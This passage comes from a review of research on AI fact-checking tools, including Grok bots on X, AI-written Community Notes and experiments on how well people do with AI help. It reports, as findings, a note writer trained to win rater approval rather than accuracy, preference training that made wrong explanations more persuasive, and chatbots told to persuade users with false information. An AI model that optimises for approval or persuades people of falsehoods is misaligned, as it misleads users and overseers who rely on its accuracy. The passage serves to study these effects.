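The gain could have been larger. The AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9 per cent of the questions, so a system that always chose correctly between their answers could have added almost nine points. The AI's confidence could not identify those questions, because it was often just as high for wrong answers as for right ones. Xu and colleagues also measured confidence differently from the DeepMind study. They asked the model how sure it was and averaged its replies, after finding that this predicted accuracy better on their data than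 agreement among repeated answers.

Google DeepMind's researchers also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 questions where the AI was least confident, people's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, roughly the same as the AI's own 37.7. Nearly all the clear improvement was on questions the AI had answered correctly. People tended to stick with the first answer they saw, even when the second was right.

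The kind of question may be a better guide than confidence to when to rely on people. On a set of factual questions that required web searches, people did well when a single search could find the answer, while the AI was better at combining several facts. Xu and colleagues suggest that a system could use such patterns to decide which questions to send to people, but they have not yet built one.

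## Fact-checking bots and AI-written notes on X

People on the social media platform X check claims with AI in public. Anyone can tag Grok, X's chatbot, in a reply to ask whether a post is true, and the answer appears in the thread. AI programs also write many of X's Community Notes, short comments that appear under misleading posts if volunteers rate them helpful. Researchers can study huge numbers of these real questions, answers and ratings. But they cannot see what readers believed before or afterwards, so most of these studies do not measure users' accuracy.

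### What people ask the bots

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected English-language fact-check requests that people sent to Grok or to a similar bot from the search company Perplexity between February and September 2025. The latest version of the paper, from September 2026, counts 1,555,275 requests, according to Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?* Other versions gave 1,671,841 and, as the news site Indicator reported, almost 1.4 million.

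Any such total depends on what counts as a request, since some people tag a bot only to mock the author of a post. Wack and Warren used a language model to classify the queries in their own sample, and it labelled 24.4 per cent as rhetorical or as containing no question. Renault and colleagues excluded only about 5 per cent of answers as humorous.

Far more Republicans than Democrats asked Grok, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Supporters of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, which matches earlier findings from professional fact-checkers and crowds.

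Wack and Warren took a 10 per cent sample of the queries to Grok from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". Among the 19,042 posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4 per cent to be true. Laboratory studies often use equal numbers of true and false claims, which seems to be about the right mix for people who tag a bot. The share comes from Grok's own verdicts, but it hardly changed (50.2 per cent) when the researchers used a Perplexity model's judgements on 600 sampled queries instead. Grok also gave a mixed verdict on a fifth of the posts it answered questions about, and experiments with only two possible answers leave such cases out.

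### Agreement with fact-checkers

To judge the bots' answers, Renault and colleagues compared them with those of professional fact-checkers. The results changed between versions of the paper:

| | Version from early 2026 | Version from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts compared | 100 | 188 |
| Grok agreed with a fact-checker | 54.5% (bot on X) | 57.9% ("Grok-3") |
| Perplexity's bot agreed with a fact-checker | 57.7% | |
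| Fact-checkers agreed with one another | 64.0% | 59.3% |

Grok's shortfall shrank from 9.5 points to 1.4, and more than half of that change came from the fact-checkers agreeing with one another less.

An agreement rate of 57.9 per cent does not mean that Grok was wrong 42 per cent of the time. Suppose there are only two possible verdicts, each fact-checker is right on 80 per cent of posts, and their mistakes are independent. Two fact-checkers would then agree on 68 per cent of posts (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and a bot that was always right would agree with either of them on only 80 per cent. In reality, fact-checkers may share sources and habits, so they could sometimes agree because they made the same mistake. A bot that avoided those shared mistakes would have a lower agreement rate as a result.

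How a study treats unclear verdicts matters just as much. In the earlier version, Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6 per cent of the posts that both rated. On 13.6 per cent, one verdict was "true" and the other "false", and on the remaining third they disagreed more mildly. Wack and Warren found much higher agreement in 2026. A Perplexity model agreed with 84.2 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 per cent of its "false" ones, but they left out posts on which Perplexity gave no clear verdict. If the earlier comparison had also kept only clear verdicts, agreement could have been as high as 79 per cent (52.6 / 66.2).

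### The model and the product

In the early 2026 version, Renault and colleagues also tested Grok through its programming interface (API), which lets software send questions directly to the model. Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often through the API than the Grok bot did on X. The API's agreement rate was not significantly different from the rate at which fact-checkers agreed with each other, while the bot's was significantly lower.

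The bot is a product built around a model. Its operator chooses the model version, the instructions, the tone and what the bot can search, and each question comes with a post and a thread of comments. Any of these could explain the gap. The headline experiment also found a difference between versions of the same model: GPT-3.5 was unsure far more often through the API than in the ChatGPT answers that participants saw. A model's score, such as those in the PolitiFact test, is therefore only a rough guide to how a bot that uses it will perform. It is unclear whether the newest figure describes the bot or the model, because people could use "Grok-3" directly or through the bot.

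The wording of the question also differs. When Full Fact tests chatbots on claims it is about to cover in articles, its reporters write a neutral question about each claim. When someone types "is this true?" under a video, the bot has to infer which claim they mean.

The product also determines how much evidence people get. In Wack and Warren's sample, 30.4 per cent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, 59.8 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8 per cent offered no support. Most people who asked therefore received a verdict and an explanation without a named source or link. In several of the experiments on explanations, people given this kind of help were the worst at catching mistakes.

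### Whether the answers change beliefs

Renault and colleagues also ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States. The AI fact-checks shifted the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. That comparison is rough, because the other studies used different claims and participants.

Participants' responses split along party lines when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. In the formula for assisted accuracy, the name shown above an answer does not change p, but it can change how often people follow right and wrong verdicts.

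The experiment also didn't let participants choose a bot, whereas people on X can ask whichever one they trust. If Republicans mostly ask Grok and Democrats mostly ask Perplexity, distrust of the bot may affect the person asking less than it affects others who read the reply.

### Who sees a reply

The bot's answer usually informs the person who asked and hardly anyone else who saw the post. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025, the bot's first months on X. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. About 80 per cent of the prompts were themselves replies within a thread, where a casual reader may never scroll. A few replies may still have had very large audiences, which a median would not show.

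Community Notes appear directly under the post, so they can reach far more of its readers, but few of the posts that people ask Grok about get one. Of the 69,157 posts in Bobek and colleagues' data, 4.9 per cent received a note, displayed or not. Where the user had asked Grok to verify something, 10.0 per cent received a note and 2.2 per cent had one rated helpful. Wack and Warren found somewhat higher shares in early 2026, when 15.6 per cent of 29,294 queried posts had a note and 3.3 per cent had one that was displayed. The two sets of figures do not show a simple trend, because Wack and Warren excluded replies, which rarely get notes, and AI programs had begun writing notes in the meantime.

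Grok is also much faster. In the 2026 sample, it answered after a median of 59 seconds, whereas the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. But these are waiting times. Neither study shows how much time Grok saved people, because neither measured how long they would have spent checking the claim without it.

Someone who wrongly doubts a true post can get reassurance from Grok but not from a displayed note. Contributors may write notes saying that a post is accurate, and had written 2,981 of them on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, but X's rules prohibit displaying them.

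### How X decides that a note is helpful

Contributors rate each note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). A simple average would let the larger political camp decide, so X's software fits a model to all the ratings at once. In simplified form:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software infers each rater's viewpoint, as a number, from whom they have agreed and disagreed with before. In practice, this number corresponds closely to political left and right. The last term accounts for support that comes from one side. The note's score is what remains, and X displays the note if that score is above a threshold.

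Suppose 80 of 100 raters find a note helpful, but all 80 are on the left and the 20 who object are on the right. Another note gets 70 helpful ratings out of 100, 35 from the 50 raters on each side. Leaving out the first two terms and coding the viewpoints as −1 and +1, the best fit gives the first note a score of 0.5 and a slant of −0.5. The second note gets a score of 0.7 and no slant, so it ranks higher despite having fewer supporters. The software also pulls every score towards zero, which affects notes with few ratings more.

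A high score means that raters who usually disagree with each other approved of the note. It does not measure accuracy, because the calculation uses no reference labels. A note that repeats a mistaken belief can score well if both sides share that belief, and an accurate note may never appear if one side resents it. The score also does not measure whether a note changes beliefs. The raters are volunteers judging whether it would be useful to others, and many may have already known the answer.

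Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite a 2024 study of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97 per cent of them entirely accurate. But those notes predate the AI writers, and good sources on that subject are easy to find.

### AI notes and human notes on the same posts

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to connect AI programs to Community Notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran such a program from November 2025 to January 2026. It received posts that enough users had flagged as possibly misleading. A Grok model searched the web and X for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then decided whether a note was warranted. It skipped 29.0 per cent of posts as unlikely to mislead anyone and 6.9 per cent for lack of evidence. It wrote notes for the rest, and each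 note had to pass automatic checks of its links, length and tone.

The program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts. The analysis uses 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Displayed on X | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Judged not helpful by X's system | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Average score | 0.25 | 0.24 |
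| Average score, same raters for every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Would be displayed, same raters | 2.40% | 1.89% |

The AI notes look worse in the second row, where they were at a disadvantage because the program could write a note only after users had flagged a post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66 per cent of the human notes came first. The last two rows remove much of this disadvantage by including only ratings from people who had rated every note on the post. In that comparison, the AI notes had a significantly higher average score. The difference in the share of notes that would be displayed could be due to chance, and both shares are low because so few ratings remain.

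The AI notes' advantage varied with the rater's politics. In one of Li and Bakker's models, politically neutral raters scored AI notes about 10 points higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 100. The difference was similar for left-leaning raters but only about one point for right-leaning raters. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71.0 per cent of the time, rated the AI note higher 15.8 per cent of the time, and rated the human note higher 13.2 per cent of the time. The AI notes were labelled as AI-written, so the ratings reflect people's opinions of AI as well as of the text.

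When giving reasons for their ratings, raters were more likely to credit AI notes than human ones with good sources (58.2 per cent against 51.2) and less likely to call them argumentative or biased. But among ratings of less than fully helpful, they called AI notes "incorrect" about as often as human ones (24.0 and 22.6 per cent). Better sources may well make a note more accurate, but nobody independently checked whether these notes were right.

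The AI's most distinctive failure was writing notes on posts that did not need them, which had little to do with accuracy. Raters who were not fully satisfied with a note said it was not needed in 36.6 per cent of cases for AI notes, compared with 25.7 per cent for human notes. Often the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion as though it were a factual claim. A benchmark that supplies only claims to be checked would not reveal this failure, because it does not test whether a post needs checking.

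### A writer trained on the ratings

AI programs soon came to write many of the notes that X displays. Indicator put their share of helpful notes at 11 per cent in December 2025 and about 18 per cent in early January, and in May 2026 it reported that eight bots were writing half of the notes. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X, describe the largest of these programs, the Community Writer. In June 2026 the Community Writer wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of the displayed ones, while using only 22 per cent of contributors' ratings.

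It achieves this mostly by being selective. In four weeks, the broadest of its feeds supplied 682,889 posts. One model predicted which posts were likely to get a displayed note and kept 116,649. The Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 of them and, after further filtering, submitted notes on 8,981. X displayed notes on 946 of these. Another model monitors incoming ratings and can delete a failing note after as few as three, which saves the volunteers' time.

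One of its writing models had extra training on what raters had found helpful before, and other models predict whether raters will approve a note. A note usually has to be right to please raters, but the training also rewards anything else they like, such as a neutral tone. Helpfulness ratings are therefore weaker evidence of accuracy when a program has been built to obtain them. The same problem arises when developers train chatbots on raters' preferences. Miller and colleagues report display rates, views, ratings and speed, but no separate check of the notes' accuracy.

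The program also skips posts that too few people are likely to see, because a note needs about ten ratings before X can display it. A false rumour in a small group would probably get no note, although anyone in the group could still ask Grok about it.

It is hard to tell whether AI notes add to human ones or replace them. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86 per cent between September 2025 and September 2026. Among posts with a displayed note in June, 42 per cent had no human note and 30 per cent had no AI note. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that the two complement each other. But on posts where the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note, the Community Writer was first 60 per cent of the time, so some people may have decided not to write a note because one was already there.

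According to Indicator, a working paper by Zhou and Hou found that note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below their earlier trends in the three months after the Grok bot arrived on X. The comparison assumes that those trends would otherwise have continued, but other changes on the platform could also have caused the drop. Bobek and colleagues found no sign that posts with more questions to Grok drew either fewer or more notes. This is consistent with a general decline, because people could lose interest in Community Notes as a whole without avoiding particular posts.

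### What field data and experiments can each measure

Data from X show which claims people choose to check, how long they wait for an answer and how many others see it, and can show what people do afterwards. A study that Miller and colleagues cite found that reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared, though people may stop sharing a post to avoid embarrassment while still believing it. A laboratory study cannot reproduce how people use fact-checks on X, because its participants check the claims they are given and read answers they might have scrolled past at home.

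Data from X cannot show whether an answer made someone more accurate, because a person who tags Grok and then leaves the conversation does not reveal what they would have believed without the answer. Comparing people who asked with people who did not would hardly help, since those who asked already had doubts. An experiment avoids both problems by randomly assigning who sees an answer.

The effect on the public depends on the effect per reader, which has to be measured in an experiment, and the number of readers, which has to come from the platform. If 10 in every 100 readers become more accurate, a Grok reply with 44 readers helps about four people, and a note with 100,000 readers helps about 10,000.

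X could measure both at once by hiding a random selection of notes from a small share of users for a few days, then asking people in each group whether they believed the claims. Outside researchers cannot run that test, but all notes are public, including those that X never displays. Researchers could give professional fact-checkers a random sample of AI and human notes, without saying which were which, and find out how often each kind is right.

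## Whether a more accurate model makes its users more accurate

To test whether a more accurate model makes a claim-verification tool's users more accurate, researchers need people to do the same task with at least two models, or with one whose accuracy can be varied. Most such tests have used other tasks, such as exam questions, income predictions and photographs of faces, so their results apply to fact-checking only by analogy. In most of these tests, users were more accurate with a better model, but the gain was much smaller than the difference in accuracy between the models.

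### Two models and 396 exam questions

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured how well people and language models, separately and together, answered 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam questions. The questions covered physics, moral judgement and three levels of mathematics. The stronger model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the weaker one was Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b.

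For the main study, 650 online workers each answered three questions alone and nine with one of the two models, without knowing which. Some had to answer each of the nine themselves before chatting with the model, while others started with the chat. They earned ten cents for every correct answer. The researchers prevented them from copying and pasting the question, to imitate someone who has a question in mind rather than on the screen.

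Chang and colleagues tested the models alone in two ways. In the letter-only test, which many leaderboards use, the model must reply with just A, B, C or D, so it cannot work through the problem first. In the free-text test, the model receives the question and options with no further instructions, and GPT-4o picks out the answer from its reply. On high-school mathematics, GPT-4o was right 49 per cent of the time in the letter-only test and 85 per cent in the free-text test. Averaged over models and subjects, letter-only scores differed from the accuracy of the models' users by 21 percentage points, and free-text scores by 10. Some of the mismatch between benchmarks and users therefore comes from testing models differently from how people use them.

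This table gives the free-text scores and the results for people who went straight to the chatbot:

| | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People with Llama | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 99% | 92% | 88% | 86% | 78–81% |
| High-school mathematics | 85% | 70% | 64% | 62% | 41–45% |
| College mathematics | 73% | 52% | 41% | 46% | 28–40% |
| Physics | 97% | 84% | 62% | 67% | 46–55% |
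| Moral judgement | 72% | 79% | 49% | 72% | 73–79% |

(The last column gives a range because the people assigned to each model also differed a little when working alone.)

On average, GPT-4o alone was 25 points more accurate than Llama alone. The gap between their users was 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among those who answered first. People with GPT-4o did better in every row of the table, so the benchmark did pick the better model. But a company that paid a high price for GPT-4o expecting a 25-point gain would have got a fifth to a third of that.

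A model's accuracy on an individual benchmark question poorly predicted its users' accuracy on the same question. The correlation was 0.45 for people who went straight to the chatbot and 0.46 for those who answered before using it. Noise lowered these correlations because only a few people answered each question with each model, but Chang and colleagues calculated that noise alone would have left them between 0.88 and 0.94. Adding people's accuracy without the chatbot to the prediction raised the correlation only to 0.63 and 0.55 in the two groups.

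### What went wrong in the conversations

Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the conversations. Only 34 per cent matched the benchmark's assumption that the user types a near-copy of the question, the model answers, and the user submits that answer.

In more than 300 conversations about questions that GPT-4o always got right on its own, the user still ended up with a wrong answer. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36 per cent of these conversations, no clear answer in 43 per cent, and a wrong answer in 21 per cent. Most of the users did not begin by copying the question closely, and they often left out information that the model needed to solve it. In the formula for assisted accuracy, most of this loss comes from a fall in p, the tool's own accuracy, rather than in how often users follow it.

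Users also made up for some of the models' weaknesses, which helped narrow the gap between the models. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model alone got right less than 10 per cent of the time but a user answered correctly. In nearly half of these conversations, the model had given the right answer, so the user's way of asking seems to have helped. In others, the user overruled a wrong answer, which happened more often with Llama.

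People who check claims may lose less of a model's accuracy than these participants did, because the claim is usually in writing and they can paste it. But they can still ask vague questions about it, as people do with bots on X.

Testing every new model with people is expensive, so Chang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to imitate their participants. They trained it on the conversations for 60 per cent of the questions and tested it on the rest. When people used GPT-4o, their accuracy had a correlation of 0.63 with that of the simulated users, compared with 0.49 for the free-text score. For Llama the improvement was small, from 0.61 to 0.65. A developer could use such a simulation to decide which versions are worth testing with people, but this one was trained on conversations with the same two models and might be much worse at predicting how people would use a third.

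### How much of the improvement reaches users

Studies can be compared by dividing the rise in users' accuracy by the rise in the model's. The ratio is 1 for people who copy every answer and 0 for people who ignore the model. In ChatBench, it was 9/25, or 0.36, for people who went straight to the chatbot and 5/25, or 0.20, for those who first answered on their own.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found a much closer link between an AI's accuracy and its users' accuracy. They asked 300 online workers to make 50 predictions each, either about whether a defendant would reoffend within two years or about whether someone had a high income. Two hundred of them saw an AI's prediction for every case. In this group, the AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of the user's, and each extra percentage point of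 AI accuracy was associated with about 0.7 points more user accuracy. The income model, which was right 84 per cent of the time, clearly improved people's predictions, but the reoffending model, which was right 69 per cent of the time, had no detectable effect.

The figure of 0.7 probably overestimates the effect of a better model. Within each task, everyone had the same model, and its accuracy varied only because each person received a different random set of 50 cases. Someone who drew easy cases would have seen more accurate AI predictions, but would also have done better without them. Alufaisan and colleagues could have measured this with the people who saw no AI predictions, but they left them out of the analysis.

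*The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2022) reports far smaller gains. Participants judged whether images showed real people or computer-generated faces. In one part of the study, they saw an "AI" verdict above each image that was right 90 per cent of the time. The researchers had written these verdicts themselves, so the errors may not have resembled those of a real detector. People who saw the verdicts were right on 63 per cent of the images. When the screen also showed the AI's 90 per cent accuracy rate, they were right on 65 per cent.

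Those were the best results in the study, but they were still low. Participants would have scored 90 per cent by copying the labels. Even answering "computer-generated" every time would have scored 67 per cent, because two-thirds of the images were computer-generated.

| | Rise in the model's accuracy | Rise in users' accuracy | Users' gain per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, straight to the chatbot | 25 points | 9 points | 0.36 |
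| Chang and colleagues, own answer first | 25 points | 5 points | 0.20 |
| Alufaisan and colleagues | varied by chance | | about 0.7 |
| Boyd and colleagues, accuracy not stated | 30 points | 2.8 points | 0.09 |
| Boyd and colleagues, accuracy stated | 30 points | 5.6 points | 0.19 |

Boyd and colleagues conclude that people sense how good an AI is even if nobody tells them, because participants agreed 63 per cent of the time with labels that were right on 90 per cent of images, but only 48 per cent of the time with labels that were right on 10 per cent. Most of that difference would appear even if participants had ignored the labels. Someone who is right on 56 per cent of images without help would agree with the first set about 55 per cent of the time and with the second about 45 per cent, because the first set is right more often.

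Feedback may explain much of the difference between the studies' results. Alufaisan and colleagues told participants after every prediction whether they had been right, so people had 50 chances to notice that the AI was worth following. Boyd and colleagues mention no such feedback.

### When the less accurate model is the better choice

The studies so far suggest that users do at least somewhat better with a better model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, argue that they can also do worse. In their model of teamwork, the user sees the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepts the answer or does the task alone. A right answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs β points. Doing the task costs a further λ points of effort. If the user is right on a share h of the tasks they do alone, accepting is the better option whenever:

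AI's confidence ≥ h − λ / (1 + β)

Take a user who never makes a mistake when checking a claim personally (h = 1), with β = 1 and λ = 0.5. This user should accept any verdict with a confidence of at least 0.75 and check the rest. Now suppose that two invented models each give 50 confident and 50 doubtful verdicts:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Confident verdicts, which the user accepts | 46 of 50 right | 49 of 50 right |
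| Doubtful verdicts, which the user replaces | 37 of 50 right | 25 of 50 right |
| Model's own accuracy | 83% | 74% |
| User's final accuracy | 96% | 99% |
| Points, after effort | 67 | 73 |

Model X would score nine points higher than Model Y on any benchmark. But it gets 12 more claims right among the doubtful ones, which the user checks anyway, so those 12 don't help. Model Y makes three fewer mistakes on the claims where the user relies on the model, and the user does the same amount of work with either one.

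The result depends on users checking the doubtful verdicts. If they accepted every verdict, they would be nine points more accurate with Model X. Bansal and colleagues assume that people behave rationally and trust the confidence figure, but Google DeepMind's raters followed wrong verdicts even when the screen showed a low confidence score.

The paper's experiments, which involve no human participants, also show how hard it is to build something like Model Y. Bansal and colleagues trained models on six datasets to maximise the team's expected score instead of accuracy. The expected score usually rose, but they calculated it by assuming that the model's stated confidence was correct. When they counted points for actual right and wrong answers, the new models scored lower on all four real-world datasets, which covered credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. Bansal and colleagues have proved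 that the most accurate model can be the wrong choice, but not that this happens often.

### Mistakes that are harder to spot

Another way for a less accurate model to be safer is for its mistakes to be more obvious. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure of this, which they call error verifiability. A rater first sees a question and a model's answer, and judges whether the answer is right. In a second test, the rater also sees the model's explanation. The researchers then sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the first judgement was right. The score is the average of the raters' accuracy with the explanation in each group:

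balanced verifiability = ¼ × (accuracy in group 1 + group 2 + group 3 + group 4)

Because each group counts equally, a rater can't score well just by accepting every answer from a model that is usually right. That rater would score 1 in the two groups of right answers and 0 in the two groups of wrong ones, for an average of 0.5.

The raters in the main experiments were three small language models, not people. Zhu and colleagues found moderate agreement between these models and 19 students on 40 competition mathematics problems. The explanations did not help the students, who were right 83.6 per cent of the time without them and 80.9 per cent with them. The researchers made no such comparison for factual questions, which are closer to claim verification.

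Across seven models and five benchmarks, the most accurate models tended to have the lowest verifiability, mainly because of their wrong answers. The same happened during the training of a single model, Tulu 3.1. On school mathematics, training on people's preferences lowered raters' accuracy from 72 to 60 per cent on the wrong answers that they had already misjudged without an explanation. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training made the explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers, and so removed clumsy passages that might have made raters suspicious.

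A less worrying explanation may be at least as important. Like the invented tool B, a stronger model may have fewer obvious mistakes left. Sorting answers by whether the rater got them right at first only roughly corrects for this. The small raters may also be unable to follow the stronger models' mathematics. Finally, a model that answers 95 per cent of 200 questions correctly leaves only ten wrong answers, which determine half of its score.

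Whatever the cause, better writing did not fix it. Rewriting the explanations in simpler language or as numbered steps had no consistent effect. For factual questions, what worked was to have a stronger model check each statement in the explanation and mark the doubtful ones, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. Raters needed information that the original explanation did not contain. (A developer with access to that stronger model might, of course, prefer to use its answers in the first place.)

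### Learning whether to trust the tool

People could still do well with a tool whose mistakes are hard to spot, if they learned from experience how often to follow it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in a series of experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. In the fifth, the chatbot always disagreed with the participant's original answer.

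| Adopted the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation | Chatbot right four times | Chatbot wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of own answer, told the truth after each chat | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of own answer, never told | 90% | 89% |
| Sure of own answer and right, told the truth after each chat | 67% | 21% |
| Sure of own answer and right, never told | 38% | 48% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments with about 120 students each, and the last two from a third with 420 students, in which the researchers assigned feedback at random. With feedback, people became much more careful after four bad answers, although most of those who were unsure still went along with the chatbot. Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no detectable difference, as the gap between 38 and 48 per cent could be due to chance. Trust seems to start high. In the experiments with feedback,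 it mostly fell when the chatbot was wrong and rose little when it was right.

These chatbots were unusually bad advisers. They were instructed to persuade, including with false information, and no tool on the market is wrong every time. Participants also could not look anything up. But in two of the rows, someone told participants the right answer within minutes, which gave them an advantage over most people who check claims. A reader who asks a chatbot about a rumour may never find out whether the answer was right.

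A fourth experiment compared a chatbot with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. The chatbot persuaded people 83 per cent of the time, while the human advisers persuaded them 65 per cent of the time. An unbroken record of good advice made people more willing to follow the chatbot but had no clear effect on how often they followed a human adviser.

When people got no feedback and were unsure, about nine in ten adopted the chatbot's answer. If users do the same, their accuracy will rise and fall almost in step with the chatbot's. The benchmark score then matters more for choosing a model than it did in the study of faces, where people mostly relied on their own judgment. It matters especially for people who have only a poor tool, because they will follow it about as readily as a good one.

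### Removing the person

If a tool is more accurate than its users, a developer could use its verdicts without asking them, and the benchmark score would then be the right basis for comparison. A good deal of evidence supports this objection. In Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, only 14 of the 200 people who saw the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found a similar pattern. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and models have improved so much since then that the AI is probably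 more accurate than people in many more cases.

But a tool can still fall short of its benchmark score when users no longer make the final decision. In ChatBench, users had to put the question to GPT-4o, and most of those who failed on questions it could always answer alone had never received the right answer from it. Accepting its replies automatically would have left most of those errors in place. The benchmark score is a fair guide to how a tool performs unattended only if claims reach it in the same form as in the benchmark, for example when software extracts complete sentences from published articles.

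People can also improve on a more accurate tool if they judge the claim before seeing its verdict. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI answer independently. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. In all ten of their datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 points on average. The second person decided 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

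This method amounts to a majority vote among two people and the tool. If each person is right on a share h of claims, the tool is right on a share p, and their mistakes are independent, the result is right when both people are, or when one person and the tool are:

accuracy = h² + 2 × h × (1 − h) × p

With a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time, the vote beats the tool only if each person is right more than 75 per cent of the time. With a tool that is right 98 per cent of the time, the threshold is 87.5 per cent. In practice people need to be better than that, because they share some of the AI's mistakes. In Berger and colleagues' data, when the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person sided with the AI more than half the time. So the case for removing people gets stronger as tools improve, at least where people have no information that the tool lacks.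 Dividing the work by confidence, as Google DeepMind did, is another way to keep people only where they are more accurate than the tool.

That objection doesn't apply to many claim-verification tools, though, because their purpose is to help people judge claims. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a rumour is true still has to decide what to believe, and a correct answer doesn't help if they don't believe it. A newspaper could in principle publish a tool's verdicts unread, but an editor would still be responsible for them and would want to know how accurate the staff are when they use the tool.

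The objection is strongest when software acts on the verdict directly, as when an AI company scores millions of answers for training. The claims also have to resemble those in the benchmark, and a trial has to show that reviewers overturn more correct verdicts than wrong ones. Even then, it would be sensible to have a few people judge a random sample of claims without seeing the tool's verdicts, because otherwise the company might not notice if the tool began to fail on a new kind of claim.

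## What people can do after the tool is taken away

Most experiments with claim-verification tools end while people still have the tool. Someone who checks rumours with a chatbot for months might learn to judge them, or might get out of practice. Few researchers have then taken the tool away and tested people on new claims.

### A month with a persuasive chatbot

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to judge whether news items were real or fake. Each item was a headline with a picture, both either genuine or generated by AI. The study held sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. Of the 105 people who started, 67 completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks.

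In each session, participants first judged four items alone. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot, for up to nine exchanges each, and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items without the chatbot. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, searched the web for the headline and examined the picture for signs of manipulation. It was instructed to persuade people who had answered wrongly and support those who had answered correctly.

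Accuracy was on average 21.3 percentage points higher after the discussion than before it. On the new items at the end of the session, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The paper's abstract gives both figures as percentages, but the results section shows that they are percentage points. For example, a fall from 80 to 64.7 per cent is a drop of 15.3 percentage points, or about 19 per cent of the starting value.

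Bad advice is unlikely to explain the fall. The researchers had tested the chatbot on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it misclassified, so participants discussed only items it had classified correctly. This selection probably also made the 21-point gain larger than it would be in ordinary use, where the chatbot would sometimes be wrong.

Nearly all of the fall in accuracy came from fake items, where it dropped by about 13 points every two weeks. Accuracy on real items hardly changed. People seem to have become worse at telling the two apart, at least at the end of a session, rather than only more trusting. Greater trust alone should also have led them to accept more of the real items.

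### What a group without AI would have shown

The judgements at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, because in weeks 2 and 4 people made them after two weeks without the chatbot. Accuracy on these judgements was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but the difference could be due to chance (interval: 15.3 points lower to 1.7 higher). People showed no sign of having learned to spot fakes, and it is unclear whether they lost any skill.

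Rani and colleagues point out that people's accuracy after using the chatbot fell faster (7.7 points every two weeks) than their accuracy before using it (3.5 points). They suggest that people became briefly dependent on the chatbot, or tired, and partly recovered between sessions. That may be right, but judging by the published standard errors, the difference could also be due to chance.

The larger problem, which the paper acknowledges, is that it had no control group doing the same tasks for a month without AI. Such a group's scores might have fallen just as much, because by the third session people may have been bored or hurrying to collect the bonus for finishing, and the later items may have been harder. Or the group might have improved with practice, as Google DeepMind's raters seem to have done, in which case the chatbot would have harmed people's performance more than the fall in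 their own scores suggests.

### Trattner's two measures

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a design that would include the missing comparison. Researchers randomly assign people to four kinds of practice:

- **Answer-first AI:** the tool shows its verdict and explanation before the person judges the claim.
- **Evidence-first AI:** the tool shows evidence, and the person has to record a judgement before seeing the same verdict and explanation.
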